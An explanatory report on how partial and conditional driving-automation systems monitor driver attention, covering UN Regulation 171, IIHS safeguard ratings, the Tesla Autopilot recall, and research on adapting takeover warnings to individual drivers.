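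Every later step depends on the sensor detecting the lapse. If it misses 5 of every 100 lapses, and the warnings fail to rouse the driver in 2 of the other 95, a perfect automatic stop would help only in those 2.

A light pull or a weight on the steering wheel satisfies a sensor that measures turning force. IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation* (2024), the protocol for the institute's safeguard ratings, includes a test with an ankle weight strapped to the wheel. A touch sensor can register a resting hand, so it should produce fewer false warnings for attentive drivers, but it doesn't detect where they are looking.

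A camera can track a driver's eyes, but owners have defeated Tesla's monitoring with sunglasses, doll heads and photographs of themselves, according to *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026). According to IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, BMW's system did not react when testers covered the lens or the driver's face, and Mercedes' system had no driver-monitoring camera. A carmaker could block driver assistance whenever the camera can't see the driver's eyes, but attentive drivers in sunglasses would lose it too.

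Even a system that tracked the eyes perfectly would miss drivers who look at the road while thinking about something else. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which sets the conditions for approving Level 2 systems in countries that apply it, acknowledges that driver monitoring can't directly assess this "cognitive disengagement".

The regulation requires a warning after the driver has looked away for five seconds, during which a car at 130 km/h travels about 180 meters. This limit is generous, given the risk of even shorter glances. *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, from the European road-safety group ETSC, cites a 2006 study of real-world driving in which looking away for more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash.

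Repeated glances away from the road are harder to detect than a single long one. Under Regulation 171, looking back at the road for as little as 0.2 seconds can count as paying attention again. If a system allowed that minimum every time, a driver could alternate 4.8 seconds away with 0.2 seconds on the road and look away 96 percent of the time without a warning. The regulation requires carmakers to deal with repeated short glances but lets them choose the method. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, is more specific. Its 2023 protocol covers glances away that total 10 seconds in any 30, as well as single glances of three seconds or more.

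Lower thresholds would produce more warnings for attentive drivers, who sometimes need to look away from the road. For example, Regulation 171 doesn't count looking at the instrument panel as watching the road, so a lower threshold could penalize someone working out what a warning light means.

The table shows the latest time at which each step can begin, counted from the start of the lapse.

| | Regulation 171, eyes off the road | Regulation 171, hands off the wheel | IIHS "good" rating |
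|---|---|---|---|
| First warning | 5 s | 5 s (10 s if watching the road) | 10 s |
| Stronger warning | 8 s | 15 s (20 s) | 20 s |
| Instruction to take over | 13 s | – | – |
| Car starts to slow down or stop | 18 s | 25 s (30 s) | 35 s |

Escalating warnings work on drivers who notice them and want them to end. They do little to stop drivers who respond each time and then go back to their phones. They also don't wake every sleeping driver, and at 130 km/h a car covers 650 meters in the 18 seconds before it has to begin stopping.

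An automatic stop is for drivers who don't respond. If a system can propose or initiate lane changes, Regulation 171 also requires it to be able to move toward a slower or emergency lane on a highway when that is safe. A mistaken stop could put an attentive driver at risk of being hit from behind, which gives carmakers a reason to trigger stops late.

Simply switching off the assistance would be worse. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes 55 crashes in which drivers seem to have switched off Autopilot's steering without realizing it, in 43 cases less than five seconds before the crash. IIHS therefore requires the car to keep steering and controlling its speed until the driver has taken over, and only then to lock the driver out of the assistance.

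Regulation 171 requires a lockout only after the car has had to begin an automatic stop more than once in the same trip. Autopilot was stricter in the month-long study of 14 newcomers, where a single slowdown led to a lockout. Under the regulation's minimum, the driver with 12 lockouts could have switched Autopilot straight back on each time. Even the stricter lockout ends when the driver restarts the car. Another drawback is that a lockout leaves an inattentive person to do all of the driving.

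### Whose behavior the tests assume

IIHS assumes in its tests that some drivers will cheat. Besides using the ankle weight, testers cover the camera with foil, drape cheesecloth over the driver's face, and have the driver hold a phone-sized foam block in both hands. IIHS runs most tests three times and scores the worst result. This sensibly avoids rewarding a good average, but three trials can easily miss rare failures. A system that fails one time in ten has a 73 percent chance of passing all three.

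The test conditions are also easy for a camera. Testing takes place in daylight and good weather on straight, flat roads, and drivers don't wear sunglasses in the eye-tracking tests. The results could therefore overstate how well a camera monitors a tired driver at night, whose eyes are harder to see.

A system can lose points in seven categories, and it is rated poor overall if it loses more than 49 in total. It loses 30 points each for poor driver monitoring, poor attention reminders and poor emergency procedures. But a system that tracks only two of three things (the driver's eyes, head and hands) loses just five points and can still be rated good overall. Such a system could miss a driver who keeps their head up and lowers only their eyes.

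Fortune (2024) reports that, of the first 14 systems rated, only the Lexus Teammate earned the second-highest grade. Two were rated marginal and the other 11 poor. Ford's two systems met all the requirements for attention reminders but were still rated poor overall.

Rules for Level 3 have to account for drivers who were legitimately doing something else. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires the car to escalate a takeover request within four seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the car has to stop itself, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. In the illustrative distribution, about 15 percent of drivers would not have responded after four seconds and 0.3 percent after 10. The regulation therefore allows for the slowest drivers, provided the car can drive safely for those 10 seconds and the stop that follows.

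### Do warnings and lockouts change the worst drivers?

Most of the Autopilot newcomers learned quickly. IIHS reports that they took about three seconds on average to respond to the first reminder, usually by nudging the wheel, and responded about half a second sooner after the first week. They also began taking their hands off the wheel sooner after a reminder ended. As the month went on, they looked away and did other things more often around the reminders.

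The safeguard clearly changed behavior, but part of the change was drivers learning to satisfy the sensor. IIHS president David Harkey compared it to training. If the car treats a nudge of the wheel as a sign of attention, drivers will learn to nudge the wheel.

The fall in lockouts over the month may largely reflect one driver. If so, the least attentive driver changed the most, at least in how often they ignored the whole sequence of warnings. But that change took repeated lockouts, and the driver may have avoided further ones without watching the road more.

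The Volvo study doesn't support stronger reminders, because the drivers whose cars had them were the most distracted. But those drivers also drove on highways more, and IIHS quotes lead researcher Ian Reagan as saying the team couldn't attribute the differences to the software.

A better test would assign drivers to different warnings at random, but it would have to be large to show anything about the worst drivers. If one driver in 14 resembles the one with 12 lockouts, and a better warning would halve that share, researchers would need about 620 drivers per warning strategy to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. They would need far fewer to detect a change in average glance length, so a study may find that a warning "works" on average but be too small to show whether it helps the worst drivers.

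Safeguards can also keep drivers involved, rather than detect when they aren't. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports that drivers are more inclined to take an active role if they can steer without switching off the assistance. NHTSA found that Autopilot resisted drivers' steering and then switched its own steering off, while the other systems NHTSA tested paused and resumed automatically. Shared steering should help drivers who are willing to take part, but it doesn't alert a driver who is asleep.

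Evidence that safeguards prevent crashes is scarce. IIHS finds no evidence that partial automation makes driving safer. By contrast, Claims Journal's *Tesla, Rivals Get Low Marks for Automated-Driving Technology* (2024) reports evidence that automatic emergency braking halves rear-end collisions and cuts collisions with pedestrians by 30 percent. Emergency braking doesn't depend on detecting inattention, so it can help drivers whose inattention the monitoring system misses. Regulation 171 requires emergency braking in every car with an approved Level 2 system.

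### The Autopilot recall

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in the United States, covering every model with Autopilot. The company accepted that the system's controls might be "insufficient to prevent driver misuse", according to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024).

NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 13 of those crashes were fatal. For 109 crashes, investigators could estimate how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver.

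| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 |

Among 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82 percent of drivers either didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact. The drivers had still met Tesla's criteria for being engaged. Autopilot already had a lockout, which NHTSA described as a "strike out" strategy when it closed its investigation of the 2016 Williston crash, but a lockout can't stop drivers if the sensor keeps registering them as engaged.

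These crashes give a rough test of a five-second threshold. If every driver had looked away just as the hazard appeared, a warning five seconds later would have come too late in 50 of the 109 crashes. In the 19 with the longest warning time, it would have left at least five seconds, enough for about 93 percent of takeovers in the illustrative distribution to begin. This estimate is pessimistic, because many drivers had probably looked away earlier and would have received the warning sooner. But a camera wouldn't have warned anyone who was looking at the road without taking it in.

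The review covers only crashes, so it can't show how often equally inattentive drivers avoided one. NHTSA based its conclusion on a comparison of designs rather than a simple comparison of crash rates, partly because Tesla mostly receives data on crashes that set off airbags or similar devices. Only 18 percent of police-reported crashes involve airbags. The agency called Tesla an outlier for combining weak driver monitoring with a system that drivers could use very freely. By this reasoning, systems that give drivers more freedom need stricter safeguards.

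Tesla sent out the remedy as a software update. According to the description quoted by Teslarati, it covered the use of Autopilot's steering feature off highways and near traffic controls, and it introduced suspensions for drivers who repeatedly failed to show that they were paying attention. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 98.8 percent of the cars had received the remedy by January 2026. That is a very high rate for a recall, but it doesn't measure whether drivers became more attentive.

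NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla's Autopilot recall remedy in April 2024, after 20 crashes in updated cars and concerns raised by the agency's own tests. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that with the cabin camera obscured, the agency could find no difference between the original and updated software in when warnings began.

Part of the remedy was also optional and easy for drivers to reverse. According to Fortune (2024), owners had to switch on a feature that slowed the car more noticeably when Autopilot disengaged. This is a poor way to reach the least attentive drivers, who are probably the least likely to look for a safety setting.

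The crash counts don't show whether the remedy reduced the risk per mile. In the year to August 2023, NHTSA counted 216 crashes of the same three types (frontal collisions, loss of grip and accidental switching-off), or about 18 a month. In the four and a half months after the recall, it counted 20, or about 4 a month. But crashes take time to be reported, the cars didn't all receive the update at once, and NHTSA may have counted only the crashes it had already identified.

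### Changes in 2026

European regulators are allowing more capable Level 2 systems while asking for closer monitoring. In April, the Dutch vehicle authority approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) under Regulation 171. Popa reports that the review took 18 months and included 1.6 million km of driving in Europe, and that five other EU countries have accepted the Dutch approval. Drivers must pass a tutorial and a quiz before switching the system on.

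A quiz might help drivers who don't know the rules, but many of the Tesla owners Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed knew the rules and broke them anyway. The safety assessment is confidential, so outside researchers can't check how it accounted for such drivers.

In June, UN member countries adopted further changes to Regulation 171, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) describes the draft, which lets cars initiate maneuvers away from highways and while the driver's hands are off the wheel. The draft also strengthens driver monitoring and requires carmakers to report serious crashes to the authorities. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a separate proposal would allow hands-free driving at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads. Safety depends much more on the driver-monitoring camera when the car can't also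 use hands on the wheel as a sign of attention.

Some governments doubted that the evidence was good enough. During the drafting, China's representative asked whether anyone had shown that the earlier versions of the rules were safe enough, and Norway's raised a similar question. The chair of the drafting group replied that each version added new uses and wasn't meant to correct safety problems. This explains why the rules keep changing, but not whether the earlier versions were safe enough. Norway welcomed the stronger monitoring but warned that the new freedoms might bring Level 2 too close to automated driving.

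China has its own mandatory standard, and Reuters reported in July that regulators were considering tighter oversight after a fatal crash involving a Xiaomi car.

In the United States, federal regulators don't approve driver assistance systems before they go on sale, so NHTSA mostly acts after problems appear. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that in March the agency escalated an investigation of 3.2 million Teslas over how Full Self-Driving performs in poor visibility. In September, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked whether NHTSA had evaluated Tesla's safeguards when the camera is blocked or the driver is wearing sunglasses. He cited 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas. The videos suggest that Tesla's monitoring doesn't reliably prevent this, however rare it is.

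Krishnamoorthi also criticized a message that encourages drowsy drivers to "stay focused with FSD". It might help a driver who would otherwise nod off while steering, but it also encourages people to supervise a car when they are least able to.

### What strict safeguards cost everyone else

Frequent warnings annoy drivers, who may then switch the system off. A driver who switches off Level 2 steering loses some comfort, but there is no evidence that using it makes driving safer. Switching off emergency braking would be much worse, so IIHS requires cars to keep it on whenever partial automation is in use.

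If needless warnings lead careful drivers to stop using the system, while careless drivers learn to silence the warnings, the remaining users will be less attentive on average, and so riskier. Total risk could still fall, because fewer people would be using the system.

False alarms fall mostly on attentive drivers. Suppose a camera detects 95 percent of lapses and wrongly flags 1 percent of the moments when a driver is attentive. About 84 percent of the warnings would be false for someone who is inattentive 0.2 percent of the time, compared with about 4 percent for someone who is inattentive 20 percent of the time. Careful drivers would have good reason to think the camera unreliable, even though most of its warnings to inattentive drivers would be correct.

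A mild first warning makes false alarms easier to tolerate, because an attentive driver can end it with a glance or a touch. Carmakers can then reserve loud alarms and automatic stops for people who don't respond. But inattentive drivers can end the first warning just as easily.

Some people object to strict safeguards because drivers have agreed to supervise the car, and holding the carmaker responsible for their attention may reward carelessness. In court, Tesla has blamed crashes on drivers who ignored its warnings, Claims Journal reports. Under Regulation 171, too, the driver remains responsible for controlling the car.

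But the same regulation requires carmakers to guard against "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and the two duties don't conflict. A driver can be at fault for reading a phone while the carmaker is at fault for selling a system that makes this easy. People in other cars also never agreed to rely on that driver's self-control. The regulation's introduction predicts that drivers will supervise a car less as the system improves, so carmakers can't reasonably call inattention unforeseeable.

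### Drivers who may never supervise well

People are generally bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, and some may never do it well enough, whatever warnings they get. The driver with 12 lockouts in a month may be one of them, but the study can't show whether this person couldn't pay attention or just didn't want to. The difference matters because a penalty might get an unwilling driver to pay attention, but a driver who is unable to would just keep being penalized.

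A lasting suspension deals with both. A suspended driver can still drive manually, and their inattention may be dangerous then too, but the car no longer does enough of the driving to let them look away for a minute at a time. Suspension also has to be hard to evade. Tesla's remedy includes suspension after repeated lapses, but a driver who fools the camera with a photograph will have no recorded lapses to trigger it.

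The alternative is a car that doesn't need a supervisor. In June, the UN forum also adopted a regulation on automated driving systems, which must handle the driving without constant human attention. Such a system could be safer for a poor supervisor than any Level 2 car, but only if it can come to a safe stop when the person doesn't respond. Carmakers can't get the same result by adding more warnings to a Level 2 car, because if the car misses a stopped truck, the driver still has to notice it.

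## Fitting the system to the individual driver

A safeguard strict enough for the slowest driver gives most other drivers more notice than they need. A car could instead estimate what its driver needs and adjust, for example by requesting a takeover earlier, sounding a stronger alarm or blocking videos in heavy traffic. Most of the research is on Level 3 and on the time budget.

### From a prediction to a time budget

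The car first needs information about the driver, either from a stored profile, such as the driver's age and past takeovers, or from live readings by a camera or steering-wheel sensor. A model uses this information to predict the takeover time. The car then adds a takeover buffer, which is the time left in the budget after the driver takes over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, the Delft review, treats the buffer as something carmakers should set in advance, so that drivers have time to maneuver and small prediction errors do no harm.

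Suppose the model predicts 4 seconds for a driver who is watching a film at 100 km/h, and the car adds a buffer of 5.3 seconds. The car would then issue the request 9.3 seconds, or about 258 meters, before the hazard. The prediction may be wrong because the camera misread where the driver was looking or because the model learned from people unlike this driver. A buffer long enough for an empty road may also be too short in traffic.

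The review estimated a suitable buffer by subtracting typical takeover times from the time budgets that ten studies recommended. The buffer averaged 6.00 seconds and the takeover time 2.65 seconds. However, eight of the ten studies recommended the longest budget they had tested, so the average buffer partly reflects what researchers chose to test. If six seconds is about right, the buffer is roughly 70 percent of the budget, and predicting an individual driver's takeover time affects only the rest.

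In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) use the Delft experiment with 57 drivers to propose a rule for how much time a car should give its driver to take over. The car predicts how long the driver will take, then adds 6.35 seconds if the prediction is three seconds or less and 5.30 seconds if it is longer. Drivers in the experiment were given a fixed seven seconds and reported after each takeover how much more or less time they would have liked. The rule came 13 percent closer to their preferences than the fixed seven seconds.

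That is an easy standard to meet, because drivers generally wanted more than seven seconds, and a fixed budget of eight or nine might have done as well. Oddly, the rule also cuts a driver's notice from 9.35 seconds to 8.40 when the predicted takeover time rises from 3.0 seconds to 3.1.

Liang and colleagues found that takeovers went best when they began with five to six seconds left. Every driver had seven seconds to take over, so these were the takeovers that began within one or two seconds. The experiment didn't test time budgets adapted to the driver, so it doesn't show that slow drivers would do as well if they had more time.

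Drivers tend to respond later when they have more time, so adapting the notice to the driver could also make the driver slower. In two experiments listed in the Delft review, each extra second of notice added about 0.13 seconds to the average takeover time in one and 0.4 seconds in the other. If a car kept lengthening its notice to match slower takeovers, by these figures one extra second would grow to between 1.1 and 1.7 seconds before settling. The car would then rate the driver as slower, although the driver's ability hadn't changed.

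### The limits of what the car can foresee

At 100 km/h, a car that can detect an obstacle 200 meters away can give any driver at most 7.2 seconds' notice. An adaptive system can only choose when to issue the takeover request within that time.

Personal time budgets are useful mainly when the car can predict well in advance that the driver will have to take over, such as at a motorway exit on its map. If an obstacle appears suddenly, the car should request a takeover at once. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their rule isn't meant for such cases.

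Predicting a driver's takeover time would not help when the car gives almost no notice, as some do. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests of two real cars in situations that made them leave their lane. On average, one issued its takeover request 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before.

To protect a driver who is slow to take back control from sudden hazards, the car has to adjust before one appears. Slowing from 100 to 80 km/h would increase the most warning it can give of a hazard 200 meters ahead from 7.2 to 9 seconds. The car could also restrict what the driver does, such as allowing music but not reading.

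### Stored profiles and live sensing

A stored profile is inexpensive and works in the dark, but it can't show that the driver has just picked up a book. According to the Delft review, gaze strongly predicts slow responses, but the cameras that track it are less reliable in poor light or when something blocks their view. The review's text describes gaze signals as ready for use, but its table classes the evidence for them as still emerging.

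*Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* (Wan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) combined pupil size and eye movements in the five seconds before a takeover request into one score. A model then used this score, along with the driver's age, gender and experience and the situation, to predict how quickly the driver would press a takeover button. The table compares the model's accuracy with that of two other recent studies.

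| Study | Information used | Accuracy | Tested on new drivers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, 57 drivers | Fixed characteristics | Takeover time wrong by 1.01 s on average | Not reported |
| Same study | Also awareness and spare capacity | Wrong by 0.88 s on average | Not reported |
| Wan and colleagues, 27 drivers | Gaze, fixed characteristics and situation | Correct speed category 82% of the time | No |
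| Schnebelen and colleagues, 113 drivers | Ability tests and mileage | Correct about collisions 71% of the time | Partly |

The 82 percent comes from 18 correct classifications in only 22 takeovers, so the model's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 60 to 95 percent. Each driver had four takeovers, and Wan and colleagues split the takeovers at random between training and testing, so the model had almost always trained on other takeovers by the driver it was tested on. A private car could learn about its owner in the same way, but the result doesn't show how well the model would work for someone renting a car.

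The gaze score contributed more to the model's predictions than any other single input, at 29 percent of the total. Age, gender and experience together contributed 36 percent, perhaps partly because they helped the model identify individual drivers.

The improvement from 1.01 to 0.88 seconds in the Delft data is also hard to use in a car, because some of the added information, such as how drivers checked their mirrors, was collected during or after the takeover. The test by Schnebelen and colleagues is only partial because they chose their measures using the same drivers. Wu and colleagues list personalized prediction among the field's weaknesses and warn that models trained mostly in simulators may not work well on real roads.

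A system can correctly detect that a driver is looking away and still respond badly, by handing back control at that moment. Li, Blythe and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of the effects of age-friendly human-machine interfaces*, describe an experiment by Merat and colleagues with 37 drivers. One version of the simulated car returned control after a fixed six minutes, and the other returned it when it detected that the driver had looked away from the road. Drivers took over better with the fixed schedule.

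Adapting the system to the conditions may protect more people than adapting it to the driver. In *Investigating Older Drivers' Takeover Performance and Requirements*, Li (2019) had 76 people take over from a simulated Level 3 car in four kinds of weather. Older drivers had 44 of the 75 collisions or near misses, and younger drivers had 31. Fifty happened in fog and 23 in snow, but only one in clear weather. A rule that made drivers watch the road in snow and fog would have applied to 73 of the 75 cases, while a rule for older drivers would have applied to 44.

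The thesis also shows why takeover time alone is a poor basis for adaptation. Bad weather slowed the younger drivers' takeovers. It hardly slowed the older drivers' takeovers any further, but it made them much more dangerous.

### What older drivers asked for

Li, Blythe and colleagues (2019), in *Investigation of older drivers' requirements of the human-machine interaction*, interviewed 24 older drivers, aged 71.5 on average, who had used the simulated car. The drivers wanted adjustable takeover requests that came in levels and gave the reason for the takeover. They also wanted to be able to take control themselves and to have the car monitor them. Of the 62 topics in the interviews, the two they mentioned most often were being told what was happening and the reasons for a takeover.

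The researchers then tested these ideas on 39 older and 37 younger drivers. Before requesting a takeover, one interface told drivers whether the automation was on and how fast the car was going. Another gave the reason for the request, and a third did both. The combined version worked best, improving takeovers and lowering perceived workload. In both age groups, however, giving only the reason led to riskier takeovers than a basic request did, perhaps because listening to the explanation took attention away from the road. Carmakers should therefore ask older drivers what they want and also test whether it improves their takeovers.

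The best interface was a single design, improved using older drivers' suggestions, that stayed the same for every driver. The car could therefore offer it without knowing anyone's age. Basic design choices can matter more than personalization. In an experiment by Naujoks and colleagues, 16 people took an average of 2.29 seconds to react to a request to take back control when it combined sound with a visual message, but 6.19 seconds when it was only visual.

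Some preferences are also impossible to meet in an emergency. The Delft review cites a study in which older people preferred 45 seconds' notice to 15. At 100 km/h, giving 45 seconds' notice would require the car to detect the need for a takeover 1.25 kilometers ahead.

### Tailored training

Training is another way to help weaker drivers, and it doesn't require the car to predict anything. Wu and colleagues cite research by Rydström and colleagues in which novices kept takeover times within safe limits after brief training. They also cite a program by Roberts and colleagues called 3M (mistakes, mentoring and mastery), which improved takeover performance.

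These results suggest that training works, but they do not show that tailored training works better than a standard course, or that weaker drivers gain more from training. Testing whether weaker drivers gain more requires a large experiment. About 130 drivers are enough to detect an average benefit of half a standard deviation, but it takes about 500 to detect a benefit that is half a standard deviation larger for weaker drivers than for others.

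### Glasses, age limits and insurance

Wan and colleagues discarded the data of 15 of their 42 participants because of problems such as incomplete eye tracking. They don't report whether those people were older or wore glasses. The Delft experiment excluded anyone who needed glasses to drive. Researchers can exclude people whose eyes are hard to track, but a carmaker has to decide what the car does when its camera can't track a driver's eyes. If the car treats these drivers as inattentive, careful drivers with glasses get needless warnings, but if it treats them as attentive, it won't protect them when they are distracted.

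A camera that mistakes naturally narrow eyes for closed ones would create the same problem for another group. Average accuracy can hide such errors. If a camera is right 95 percent of the time for 80 drivers and 70 percent of the time for the other 20, its overall accuracy is 90 percent. People would notice the difference only if carmakers published separate results by eye shape, skin tone, age and type of glasses.

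Age limits would be simpler than cameras but cruder. Many older drivers take over faster than many younger ones, so a ban on reading for everyone over 70 would restrict capable people and miss slow younger drivers. Huang's dissertation, *Aging and Automation*, reports that factors other than chronological age predict how well people return to manual control. Like the cognitive screening test, an age limit might be easier to justify as a reason to give drivers extra practice or notice than as a reason for a ban.

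Profiles would also interest insurers, who might charge slow drivers more. But a few takeovers are a poor measure of a driver. Radlmayr found a reliability of 0.18 for a single takeover time. At that reliability, if each driver's time were averaged over six takeovers, about 43 percent of the variation between drivers' averages would be noise. Drivers who knew that insurers saw their times might also grab the wheel before checking the next lane, which would shorten their times but make the takeover more dangerous.

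Keeping the profile in the car and barring its use for pricing would reduce these risks, but investigators would need some of the data after a crash. According to the Delft review, legal disputes are likely to depend heavily on in-car recorders. The fault may lie with the design if the driver had too little notice to take over. If the notice was long, the manufacturer may blame the driver, who may reply that it encouraged complacency. A record of the prediction and the notice given for that one takeover would help settle the dispute without exposing months of driving history.

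### A minimum for everyone, with additions

Adaptation is riskiest when it takes protection away. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 takeovers, 100 are slow. A model correctly flags 60 of those but also flags 180 of the others. The standard warning is seven seconds. If the car gives ten seconds in flagged cases and five in the rest, the 40 slow drivers the model missed get two seconds less than the standard. If it gives ten and seven instead, nobody gets less than the standard and 60 slow drivers get extra time, though 180 other drivers get longer warnings than they need.

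Longer warnings do some harm, since drivers may mistake very early requests to take over for false alarms. But the Delft review proposes that results worsen only gradually when the warning is too long, whereas a warning that is too short can cause a crash. Researchers have not yet measured this relationship. If the proposal is roughly right, a system that starts from a strict minimum warning time and can only add to it is safer than one that can also shorten it.

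"Additional protection" still needs limits, because a ban on older drivers could also be called that. It would be fairer to base extra protection on the weather, what drivers are doing, and how they have performed over many takeovers. Drivers should also be able to ask for more notice, as the older drivers wanted.

The common minimum rules also have to protect drivers whom the camera can't read and those whom the model wrongly rates as quick to take back control. A carmaker might argue for a lower minimum because its cars adapt to each driver. Regulators could prevent this by requiring each car to pass the safety tests with its personal adjustments switched off.
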